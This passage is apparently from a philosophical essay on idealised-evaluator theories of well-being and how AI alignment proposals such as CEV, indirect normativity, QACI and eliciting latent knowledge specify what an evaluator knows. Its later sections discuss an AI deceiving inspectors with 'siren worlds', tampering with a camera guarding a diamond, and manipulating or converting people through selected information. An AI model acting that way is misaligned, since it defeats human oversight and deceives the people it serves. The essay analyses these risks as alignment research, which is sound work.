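A normal person must be sympathetic to appreciate the first life fully, and rather obtuse to appreciate the second. An evaluator who keeps her own personality will therefore misjudge at least one of them. In Norlin's summary, an evaluator who could fully appreciate both would be so much of a chameleon that she would have no independent personality with which to prefer either. Sobel makes a similar point in a passage from his 1994 paper that Murphy quotes, saying that the limitations we remove when we idealise someone "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

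Campbell considers an obtuse evaluator who is fully absorbed in each life while he lives it, but becomes obtuse again every time he wakes up to compare them. Campbell replies that living so many other lives would gradually make him less obtuse. That seems likely, but it supports Rosati's case, because the man who finally gives the advice is no longer the obtuse man we set out to inform. The original man may not care about this advice, just as Shemmer's labourer might not care what his mathematical self wanted for him.

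Norlin objects that Rosati never shows that such an evaluator is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. This is fair, and the problems may be matters of degree. A good novelist can imagine being a kind character and a callous one without losing her own opinion of either. She presumably doesn't fully know what it is like to be them, but an evaluator wouldn't have to either if a theory required only the knowledge the evaluator is capable of having. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory of that sort.

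Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so deal poorly with the question of what kind of person to become, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the obtuse man wishes he were kinder, his informed self can take that wish into account, but the reply doesn't help if he has no such wish.

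### Comparing two lives at a time

Much of the trouble comes from asking Nora to recover every life at once. In a postscript to the 1994 paper, written for the 2016 collection, Sobel responds to his own objection by suggesting that she may not have to. According to Bramble, Sobel now thinks it might be enough to compare a series of pairs of possible futures, without comparing every option to every other.

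Campbell had already worked out a version of this idea. His evaluator lives two lives under amnesia, as many times as she likes, and says which was more satisfying. That life gets two points and the other none, or each gets one if she cannot tell which was more satisfying. She does this for every pair. Suppose she cannot decide between X and Y, or between Y and Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so the lives have a ranking even though she could decide only one of the three comparisons.

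Campbell concedes that nobody can fully appreciate, at the same moment, a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. But people easily compare chocolate and strawberry, even though nobody can fully taste both at once. He expects all evaluators to agree, whoever they are and however we idealise them, because each life already contains its satisfaction and they only have to detect it. He suggests that even a lab rat might do this by pressing levers.

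This works only because Campbell's evaluator reports which life feels best, whereas Sobel and Railton needed to know what the informed person would want. Campbell admits that the life that feels best might be a serial killer's, which most of us would not want however satisfying it was. Comparing lives in pairs makes Nora less likely to go mad, but it does not give her a stable outlook from which to decide which life she wants. After reliving each pair, she might prefer the convent to the sea, the sea to the farm, and the farm to the convent. Each life would then score 2 points, and she would have no ranking. Bramble also doubts that pairwise comparisons could yield a reasonably detailed ranking of someone's possible lives.

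In a postscript, Sobel suggests assessing each life separately instead of comparing lives. If a life satisfied 74 percent of the preferences Nora has while living it, that figure would measure how good the life is for her. This requires no amnesia or recollection. Bramble objects that Nora's preferences about how her life is going can hardly be well informed if she knows little about the other lives she might have led. Someone who wants very little could also score close to 100 percent without ever learning that a better life was open to her.

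King (2019), also reviewing *From Valuing to Value*, found it frustrating that Sobel defends full-information theories late in the book after giving them a bleak prognosis early on. The two positions are compatible, because Sobel argues that information lets people respond to an option as it really is, which can be a good reason to want more information even if no one could have all of it. But this defence leaves him without a definite evaluator whose preferences could settle what is good for Nora.

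### A parliament of extrapolated selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson replace the single evaluator with a group. In their model, adapted from a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a computer simulates many versions of Nora, extrapolated from different starting ages and along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another. A member who cares intensely about living near the sea and hardly at all about having children could give way on children in return for votes for living near the sea.

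No member has to live more than one life, so the model doesn't need amnesia, and nobody has to recover a thousand lives or risk madness by trying. The parliament can also include both Nora at twenty and Nora at fifty, which is how Muehlhauser and Williamson deal with the problem of too many voices. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what a parliament of their own selves had decided.

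It is less clear whether voting solves that problem. It avoids comparing the strength of the two Noras' preferences, but the result then depends on how many members are extrapolated from each age. The sea wins if two members are extrapolated from Nora at twenty and one from Nora at fifty, and the convent wins if those numbers are reversed. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that the procedure may be inadequate as a definition of what is good for a person, but think it more plausible as a rough guide.

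Yudkowsky judged the parliament similarly. In his comment on their essay, he wrote that telling a programmer that a chess program should make "good moves" doesn't help her, because she needs a definition that a computer could at least approximate. The parliament appealed to him because it sounded like a procedure that a computer could approximate and that could turn a person's many possible volitions into a single coherent output. He did not find it especially plausible as an ultimate theory of value.

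The model also leaves Sobel's worry about the contemptuous evaluator mostly unanswered, as Muehlhauser and Williamson admit. Members who have led extraordinary lives may still look down on the actual Nora, and if there are enough of them, they can outvote the rest.

Its main drawback is that no member has all the experience. The sailor and the nun can learn about each other's lives only from what they tell each other. If only people who have lived certain lives can judge them, every member votes partly in ignorance and may overvalue or undervalue parts of her own life because she has nothing to compare them with. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this could be fatal to a definition of personal good. For an AI's purposes, they think how serious the problem is depends on whether the members together know enough to bring about what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live".

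Someone must also choose the parliament's members. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane, choosing at random could produce "a vote by the mad". If 90 of Nora's 100 possible lives ended in madness, a parliament of ten chosen at random would have about nine mad members. The parliament's designer could exclude them, but would have to settle on a standard of sanity and apply it before any member voted. For example, a designer who considered religious visions a symptom of madness might exclude the nun.

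The simulations also raise a moral question. To know what a life at sea is like, the simulated sailor may need to be so detailed that she is a moral agent herself. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention concerns about creating such beings and about what we would owe them. If some of Nora's possible lives are wretched, finding out what they are like could require someone to live them.

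## What do AI alignment proposals let the evaluator know?

A parliament of Noras appealed to Yudkowsky because a computer could at least approximate it. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, have the same ambition. Instead of a list of values, they give an AI a procedure that determines its values, an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea by defining the utility of a possible world $w$ as

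$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealised process of reflection}$$

A powerful AI would then take the action with the highest expected utility. The formula does not specify what happens during the reflection, and researchers have proposed very different versions of it.

### The four changes in CEV

Yudkowsky's list of changes in CEV has one item besides the three already mentioned, being "more the people we wished we were", which he put between thinking faster and growing up farther together.

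Knowing more covers simple cases like the diamond in box B. Thinking faster is different because it adds no facts. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a simple method using only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended the phrase to include thinking smarter, for instance with more neurons. That is a much larger change than an extra week's thought, because it might make you a different person.

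The third change concerns what people would like to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to stop Steve hurting others. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If the AI predicts what Fred would want with less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what a person wants in the extrapolated sense.

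Arbital has a milder example, in which someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are acting out of goodness. If they saw a printout of their emotions, they would notice a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and learning this would change their mind. Fred, by contrast, changes because the AI has imagined him with less hatred, and the only justification for doing so is that Fred wants to hate less.

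The last change, growing up farther together, rules out an evaluator who thinks alone in what Yudkowsky calls a "padded cell". People influence one another, so the AI also has to predict those influences, including the social forces that make people nicer. But Yudkowsky suggests that the extrapolation might exclude some influences as not worth following, and would not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

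Someone or something therefore has to select what reaches the extrapolated people. Yudkowsky proposes that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so that people's own standards determine which influences count. This is attractive, but those standards are partly a product of earlier influences, so a man who grew up on trash-talk television might see nothing wrong with it.

### Knowing everything the AI knows

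The 2004 essay doesn't specify how much more people would know. In Arbital's later version, the AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control.

This gives the AI a fairly concrete way to handle Fred and the boxes. The AI keeps Fred's values but replaces his beliefs about the world with its own. This standard is lower than Railton's full information, because the evaluator knows only what the AI knows. If the AI hasn't discovered that radium damages bones, the evaluator won't know it either. If the AI learned where the diamond is from the forged chart on Fred's island, the corrected Fred will still ask for box A.

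Even an accurate picture of the world may be hard to use. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, while the people it works for think in terms of solid objects. Suppose Fred wants to keep his grandmother's chair. The AI's picture contains no chairs, so it must work out which patterns in the fields Fred cares about before it can tell him anything useful. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification. They think the AI should say that the chair is the same one as a minute ago, because that is how humans explain why it looks the same. It should not say so if someone has secretly swapped the chair for a replica.

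Some facts may not translate into any human concept. The evaluator would then need teaching, as Fred did about AI, and the teaching could change what she wanted.

Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help would be to work out what this person would ask for after learning what circular preferences are and that theirs are circular. But the answer might vary wildly depending on how someone explained the idea. In that case, Arbital suggests a simpler method, such as offering all three toppings at once or letting the person choose their own pizza.

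If an informed preference fails route-independence, the AI should stop relying on it. This rule is sensible for pizza, where the alternatives are harmless. It is harder to apply to whether to keep animals for food, because letting everyone choose for themselves takes a side on how much the animals matter.

CEV tries to count only the changes in people's views that come from the improvements it specifies. Arbital gives two reasons not to have the AI predict what people will think in a thousand years instead. The AI's own actions would affect what people came to think, and if the AI did nothing, people might accidentally trap themselves in permanent bliss while trying to modify their brains. Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems to be a complicated and value-laden term, and recommends CEV only for a later AI, after its builders have learned to align simpler ones.

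### Why distant selves get a veto

Yudkowsky defined muddle as a measure of how far a person's wishes contradict each other, alongside distance (how hard a wish would be to explain) and spread (how unpredictable it is). Your volition is muddled if you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you didn't get one. More information doesn't always remove muddle. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. The AI knows where the diamond is, but it can't determine from that alone which of Fred's attitudes to respect.

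A wish is at medium distance if the person would need long education and argument before finding it obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky gives Fred's rejection of his own plan to kill Steve as an example. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would think of this rejection as a short-distance wish, much like wanting box B.

In the first version of the essay, these three quantities determined how much an extrapolated wish could influence the world, and each weakened "do this" faster than "don't do that". Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant selves place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

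The asymmetry arises partly because a veto rules out less than an instruction does. If there are a hundred possible futures, vetoing one leaves ninety-nine, while an instruction to bring one about rules out all the others. So if our distant selves are mistaken, a veto will usually do less harm than an instruction, though the future they forbid could be the best of the hundred.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules two days later and left both opinions in the essay. He had come to think that CEV should only be the "initial dynamic", the procedure an AI runs first to ask people what procedure they would prefer. If every change required a careful balance of support and opposition, people might never replace the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved the rules to a list of optional features that humanity could adopt later, which means the final version of CEV does not guarantee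 that distant selves can only say no.

Yudkowsky also considered giving a veto to someone in the present. A "Last Judge", chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He illustrated his doubts about this by imagining Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this.

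A Last Judge would see the outcome of the extrapolation without having gone through the learning that led to it, and so might reject it for being unfamiliar. But without a judge, nobody would notice if the outcome was unfamiliar because the procedure had gone wrong. Yudkowsky left open whether a judge was necessary. He was firmer that a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely, rather than guess, if people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate.

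### Different starting definitions

If the initial dynamic can rewrite itself, its designers do not have to get everything right, but Yudkowsky accepts that their starting point could affect the result. Different satisfactory definitions of volition might all lead to essentially the same final definition, or they might "fall into different self-consistent attractors".

A definition of humanity's volition is self-consistent if the people it produces would choose it again. Suppose one definition has people learn through years of discussion, and another has them learn through years of silent study. The first group might conclude that nobody can understand a moral question without hearing from others, while the second might conclude that company corrupts people's judgement. Each group would endorse the definition that had produced it, so both definitions would be self-consistent, but humanity's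 volition would still depend on which one the programmers had chosen.

Yudkowsky suggests that CEV could examine the range of starting and final definitions to see whether one obviously stands out. If several good ones remain, he is content with any that leads to a "Nice Place to Live". He compares the programmers' influence to a bird chirping outside their window, since small causes can have large effects and nobody can avoid them all.

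This attitude is reasonable if all the possible results are good. But each result is best by its own standard, so we would need some other standard to judge them all good. The bird is also a weak comparison, because a programmer who could predict the results could choose the one she liked, and a bird couldn't. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

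Arbital offers a different reason for people who disagree to accept the same procedure. Two honest scientists might disagree about the mass of an electron, with one thinking it is $9.1 \times 10^{-28}$ grams and the other $9.1 \times 10^{-34}$ grams. Neither would want to program the other's number into an AI, and both would be unhappy with a compromise. But they might agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Arbital adds that it is easier to agree on this before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never tells them the answer.

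An electron has the same mass whichever valid method you use to measure it. If human volition has several self-consistent endpoints, the method partly determines the answer, and the scientists would have something to fight over. They would then agree only if neither could predict where a given method leads.

### One person and unlimited computing power

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify the idealised process with mathematical precision. He believed the result was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

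*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises the proposal to model one person's brain mathematically and specify an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI should then use whatever utility function that person comes up with. The essay compares this to defining a number as "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which picks out exactly one number even though nobody can compute it.

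The AI could reason about what the simulated person would probably decide without running the simulation. We can be fairly sure that a decent person with centuries to think would not endorse torture, and an AI at least as capable as us should be able to conclude the same.

A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, doubted that the mathematical definition alone would let an AI infer that the person it describes would oppose torture. The definition picks out the person by searching for a model that explains scans of their brain. Suppose we replaced the scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which the scans could be recovered only by an impossibly long search. The definition would still pick out the same person, who would still oppose torture, but the AI could no longer infer this from the definition. It would have to learn what people are like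 in some other way, and the proposal's author hoped it would do so by watching people or asking them.

The simulated person has unlimited computing power. The author expected them to begin by making themselves an extremely pleasant place to work. They might then create a community of collaborators from copies of themselves, simulations of other people, or people found by simulating worlds like Earth. The procedure could therefore soon involve thousands of people, but the first person would decide who the others were and what they could learn.

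The proposal also has to specify what contact these people have with the outside world. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* argued that the people should receive no input, so that the AI could not influence them while they were defining its goal. Another doubted that people who could not observe the world could say everything that mattered about it. The proposal allowed the simulated people to do whatever they liked, including simulating the AI.

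The simulated people would need this freedom because they produce only a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible, whereas an ordinary utility function takes a description of the world and returns a number. They can make the number depend on what the AI does by including a simulation of the AI in their calculation. For instance, they could return a high number only if the AI replaced itself with a better-designed system.

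### What the simulation tells its occupant

The same discussion raised a psychological difficulty. If someone kidnapped you and made you spend the rest of your life deciding whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer, you might become mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. The author replied that a person with unlimited computing power could make their surroundings pleasant. But the person might then put off the task forever, or create an attractive companion and gradually lose interest in anything else.

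The author also pointed out the problem that the person can infer facts from their environment that no designer chose to give them. Anyone who woke up with infinitely powerful computers would soon realise that they were in a hypothetical situation. They might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter, and the realisation could affect their moral views for the next few centuries.

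Leaving facts out of the simulation could affect the result just as much. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* discusses whether the simulated brain should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, which is a reason to leave it out, but our ability to suffer from it also seems to be part of why we feel for others. The essay suggests including hunger but not letting the simulated person make decisions while hungry. It raises a similar question about how long to run the simulation, since few people have any intuition about whether a moral thinker needs two hundred years or two thousand.

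Such choices would make little difference if all careful thinkers, hungry or well-fed, eventually reached the same view. The proposal depends on this convergence, but a precise definition does not show that it will happen.

### Handing over to tomorrow's self

Christiano later replaced this design, mainly because he was not sure an AI could use it. An AI might be able to gain power in the real world but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried, though less, that people living in an infinitely powerful computer would be so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

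The new version, in an appendix to Christiano and colleagues, relies on people who might exist. Most of their report is about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera guarding a diamond. The appendix is about what researchers could do with the AI's answers if they had solved this problem for questions that people can understand.

Suppose Nora's AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight. It predicts one version of tomorrow's Nora if it locks the door and another if it doesn't. Nora asks whether each version is safe, whether she has eaten, and who she has been talking to. If one of them missed a meal, Nora will probably prefer the other. She only decides which version she would rather trust with the next decision, and doesn't try to work out the long-term effects of locking the door.

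The Nora she picks then chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a very long time. Today's Nora can't question someone who lives next week, so the AI must predict what each person in the chain would ask and decide. The last person judges the original options, and the AI takes the action it predicts she would like best. Nora can also hand over to somebody else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser.

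Today's Nora may lack the concepts to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. The AI relies on a later Nora who has acquired those concepts through an ordinary life, with plenty of time and whatever tools she and others have built, rather than trying to explain the answer to today's Nora. Each Nora receives only answers she can already understand, and remembers what a person normally would.

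Since these people live in the real world, they would not have to infer that they were in a hypothetical situation. Christiano hoped that nobody in the chain would be able to tell that the AI was only imagining them, or know how well it had positioned itself to help them. They would say what they wanted to happen next, and if the AI could not provide it, it would consider a different path from the start.

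He saw that this ignorance might not last. A later Nora might realise that something in her past had gone badly wrong, and that if she reported it, the AI would choose a path on which she never existed. She would then have a strong reason to say that everything was fine.

### Small errors over a long chain

A chain of this kind can go wrong gradually. If each daily handover has a one in a thousand chance of an error that nobody later corrects, the chance of getting through ten years without one is $0.999^{3650}$, or less than 3%. This figure only illustrates how quickly small risks add up, since people often notice that they have become bitter or gullible and do something about it.

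Christiano and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" whether the process leads to a good outcome, but reply that ordinary life involves the same risk. Everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to become wiser relies on a long series of such choices. A cautious person can take as much care in choosing a delegate as in making those choices.

This reply is fair up to a point, but people don't ordinarily search through thousands of possible tomorrows to find the self they would trust most. The most impressive application out of ten thousand is more likely than usual to come from a good liar. Christiano and colleagues mention this risk in a footnote and suggest that Nora might sometimes do better to hand over to a candidate chosen at random from a group. They also worry that a clever talker could influence her during the day in ways her questions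 would not reveal.

The AI does not need to know in detail where the chain ends. It can be confident that future people will not want to be powerless, whatever else they decide. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect it to spend most of its time keeping people safe, gathering resources and waiting for them to work out what they want. Because people can do much of the learning in real life, the information condition is less urgent than in CEV. The proposal assumes that an AI can look after people and their interests without first settling any difficult question about what is good for them.

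### One question and a fixed time to answer

Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), uses a much shorter period of thought. It specifies a person, a question and how long the person has to answer. Leake and Persson state the proposal mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

Suppose Mira receives a question at nine on Monday and has 24 hours to write an answer. This exchange actually takes place, and the AI has a record of both the question and the answer. The AI then has to work out what Mira would have written if she had received a different question, such as what an AI should do in a certain situation.

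In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the AI receives Mira's original question and answer together with an observation of the world, and returns an action. The sketch leaves some of the hardest problems in AI theory to the imagined Mira, who may have to decide how a rational agent should make choices and how it should reason about a world that includes it. The AI needs to make only one decision, because that decision can be to run the AI again with different inputs.

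Mira knows what she knew on Monday morning, what is in the new question, and anything she can find out in a day. Whoever or whatever writes the question therefore has a lot of influence over what she learns. She remembers nothing from the other imagined intervals, because each one starts with her as she was that Monday morning.

If a day is not long enough, she could write down her progress and ask for the notes to be included in another question. The next Mira would start from these notes, so a long series of Miras could work on a problem for the equivalent of centuries without any of them living for more than a day after that Monday. This should limit how far her personality can drift. But she can only pass on what she can write down. The last Mira would only have notes about days she never lived, while the evaluator in Sobel's amnesia model finally recovers the memories of all her lives.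 If nobody can judge life in a convent from a description, using more Miras and more descriptions would not solve the problem.

The project's index, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, lists posts that present QACI as a way to implement CEV or the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully before doing anything irreversible. QACI most resembles CEV on questions Mira can answer by reasoning, and resembles it less where CEV depends on people having "grown up farther together", unless Mira finds a way to bring other people into her day.

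### Leaving the details to the AI

In *Alignment*, Trott proposes instructing the AI in plain English to do what some chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted it to do. The instruction refers to the person as they were before superintelligent AI existed, so that the AI can't satisfy it by changing what they want now. Trott expects a sufficiently capable AI to understand the words as a person would.

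A reader objected that a language model given this instruction would produce whatever text usually follows such words on the internet rather than carry it out. But even an AI that sincerely tried to follow the instruction would have to decide how long "a while" is and what the person reads in the meantime. If an hour's thought and a year's thought would lead the person to different conclusions, the AI couldn't determine which to use from the plain meaning of the words.

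Another reader suggested deliberately stopping the extrapolation early. Someone twice as intelligent, with ten times as long to think and ten times as much information, might want much the same things however we made those improvements, but unlimited improvement might not lead to a single answer. The reader compared this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows up close. The suggestion is untested, but it would explain how an AI could learn something useful from extrapolation even if people's wishes never fully converge. The AI would still need some way to tell when to stop extrapolating.

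In the table, "open" means that the proposal leaves the choice to whoever, or whatever, carries it out.

| Proposal | Facts | Form | Order | Selector | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEV, Yudkowsky | More than people know now | Longer and better thought, with other people's influence | Open | The extrapolation, by standards people would endorse | Open |
| CEV, Arbital | Everything the AI knows | The AI's beliefs and all the arguments | Open, with a simpler method if explanations change the answer | The AI | Open |
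| 2012 formalisation, Christiano | What one person knows, and whatever they can compute | Centuries of thought with unlimited computing power | The simulated person's choice | The simulated person | Open |
| 2021 version, Christiano and colleagues | Answers that each delegate can understand | Questions to the AI, and ordinary life | Day by day | Each delegate, through her questions | Ordinary memory |
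| QACI, Leake and Persson | What the person knew at the start, and what the question contains | A question and a fixed time to think | Open within the interval | Whoever or whatever writes the question | Nothing from other intervals except what the question repeats |
| Plain instruction, Trott | Open | Careful thought "for a while" | Open | The AI | Open |

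## Should some information be kept from the evaluator?

In several of these proposals, an AI decides what the evaluator learns, and it could steer her without lying. To steer Nora toward the convent, her AI could show her accurate scenes of the nun's best mornings and the sailor's worst nights. This is filtered information, meaning true information that reaches the evaluator through a selection that depends on its content. Even if Nora will eventually see every scene, the AI can still choose which to show first and how vividly to show them.

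The case for withholding information applies even if the AI is honest, because a sincere search for the best option or argument might turn up something that sways the evaluator for bad reasons.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines an evil superintelligent AI that people have confined. It can only design possible futures and show them to human inspectors, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve a future, the plan works exactly as described. The AI can do harm only through its choice of futures, so it designs what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering where no inspector will look.

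The attraction can be subtle. Armstrong describes a future that at first seems complicated and rather frightening. As he studies it, it confirms ideas about a worthwhile life that he had never put into words, and every doubt leads to an insight that resolves it. He ends up thinking he understands his own values better. Successful moral reflection would probably feel much the same.

Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the story. Any future it could have designed is already among the possible futures, so a search of all of them for the one that inspectors like best may find it by accident. The search may also find what he calls a marketing world, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. People there would announce that they are happy in case somebody is watching, which people in a good future don't do, so the marketing world would score higher on any test of how happy people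 seem.

The danger grows with the size of the search. Suppose one future in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a marketing world. A search of ten million futures would find about ten acceptable ones and have roughly a one in 100,000 chance of including a marketing world. A search of ten trillion would find about ten marketing worlds, and the evaluator would rate one of them highest.

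Armstrong therefore recommends searching less. People could take the first future that meets a reasonable standard, or compare only the futures that follow from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million futures, which he thinks are unlikely to include a marketing world. One reader objected that this relies on an unstated assumption about how common acceptable futures are in the smaller set. The objection is fair, and nobody knows the true proportions. But searching less only limits how many futures the evaluator considers, and doesn't require hiding any facts about them from her.

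### Arguments outside familiar territory

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, has a similar worry about arguments. Machine-learning systems tend to do badly on cases unlike those they learned from, and people can construct inputs, called adversarial examples, that these systems get badly wrong. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. They may give sensible answers only in a small region of possible situations, and more or less random answers everywhere else.

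In one of his examples, you are playing a computer game and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May you switch it off? What if you save the game first, but never intend to resume it? What if an identical copy is running on the same computer? Leaving the game on may also be wrong, because it may be wasting resources that could do more good elsewhere. Few people have firm intuitions about such questions, so a clever argument could probably persuade them of either answer.

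Even an AI that honestly wanted to help could do damage by looking for whatever people liked most, or for the arguments they found most convincing, because it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. A dishonest AI would also have an advantage over anyone defending the person it was targeting, since it could easily check whether that person had accepted the values it was promoting, while the defender would have to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

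One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the standard. Dai replied that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour outside the familiar region as someone's real values. That seems reasonable, but it requires someone to decide where the familiar region ends.

Another critic thought explicit reasoning was more reliable than Dai's comparison suggests, since it has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that careful reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, but thought it often fails along the way, and suggested Nazism and cults as cases where people had exploited such failures in others. A third reader considered reflection itself the danger, and thought that someone whose grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people should heed the instinct that this is wrong. Dai came to see instinct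 and reasoning as checks on each other, which is a reason not to remove either when idealising the evaluator.

### How persuasive AI systems already are

There is now good evidence about how far AI systems can shift actual people's opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments in which 6,923 people in the UK took part in 18,978 online conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

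Some of the human persuaders had won places through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The most persuasive people in each of these groups won up to £1,000.

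| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

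In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

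Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. These figures are based on group averages, so they don't prove that extra claims caused the extra persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims in the conversation. The results suggest that a lot of apparent information can persuade people without informing them.

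When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect.

It is less clear what this means for an idealised evaluator, who would know which claims were false and have more than a quarter of an hour. The participants were paid volunteers who heard one side from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Idealisation should remove the last, which is a mistake in reasoning. The other two could affect even a perfect reasoner as long as she had heard only one side.

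A change of attitude is also not necessarily an error, since some participants may have heard good arguments for the first time. These experiments didn't test whether people's conclusions depend on who talks to them. To test that, researchers would need to have equally good AIs argue opposite sides to two groups of similar people, then let each group hear the other side. If the groups still disagreed, that would be evidence against route-independence.

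### What withholding costs

An evaluator who hears only what someone considers safe may lack the fact she needs. On Fred's island, everyone trusts the forged chart that puts the diamond in box A. A rule that kept out strange and unsettling claims would keep out the surveyor who could expose the forgery. The same rule would have kept the case for abolition from many slaveholders in 1800, who would have found it unfamiliar and disturbing.

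More information can also remedy deception. In Christiano and colleagues' example of a guarded diamond, the AI searches for actions after which the camera footage will look good to people, and some of those actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The result is a small siren world, which the people watching would avoid if they knew one more fact, that the footage was misleading.

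It is hard to get the AI to report that fact honestly. People can train the AI only on cases where they already know what happened. In those cases, an AI that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads the person. More information therefore helps the evaluator only if she has some reason to trust its source, but hiding the tampering from her would not help.

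Whoever decides what the evaluator may learn also influences the result. The evolutionary debunking arguments discussed earlier could drastically change someone's values, so Dale and Saad regard them as a good test for any approach to alignment. A designer who withholds these arguments because they are dangerous has in effect decided either that they are unsound or that the evaluator's present values should survive even if they are sound. But including them risks letting an unsound argument destroy good values.

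Withholding facts from an evaluator is harder to justify than limiting how someone presents them. An evaluator can still take an important fact into account if the presentation is slow or dull, but not if they never hear it.

### When learning changes what a person wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why it is difficult to recognise a bad influence when learning also changes preferences. People on both sides of this dispute tend to assume that we could recognise one. In their model, a person moves between cognitive states, which include beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each state $\theta$ has its own reward function, which scores what the AI does.

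In one example, Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories, but an AI could show him material that would make him a believer. Bob now scores seeing this material at −100, and would not want to see it even if he later became a believer. Once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100, and would want it even if he later stopped believing. No course of action is best by both scores.

An AI that adds up Bob's score at each step will convert him, because the total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If only the initial Bob counts, the AI leaves him alone, but it would also keep him a believer if he had started as one. If only the final Bob counts, the AI can influence him in any way, provided he ends up approving.

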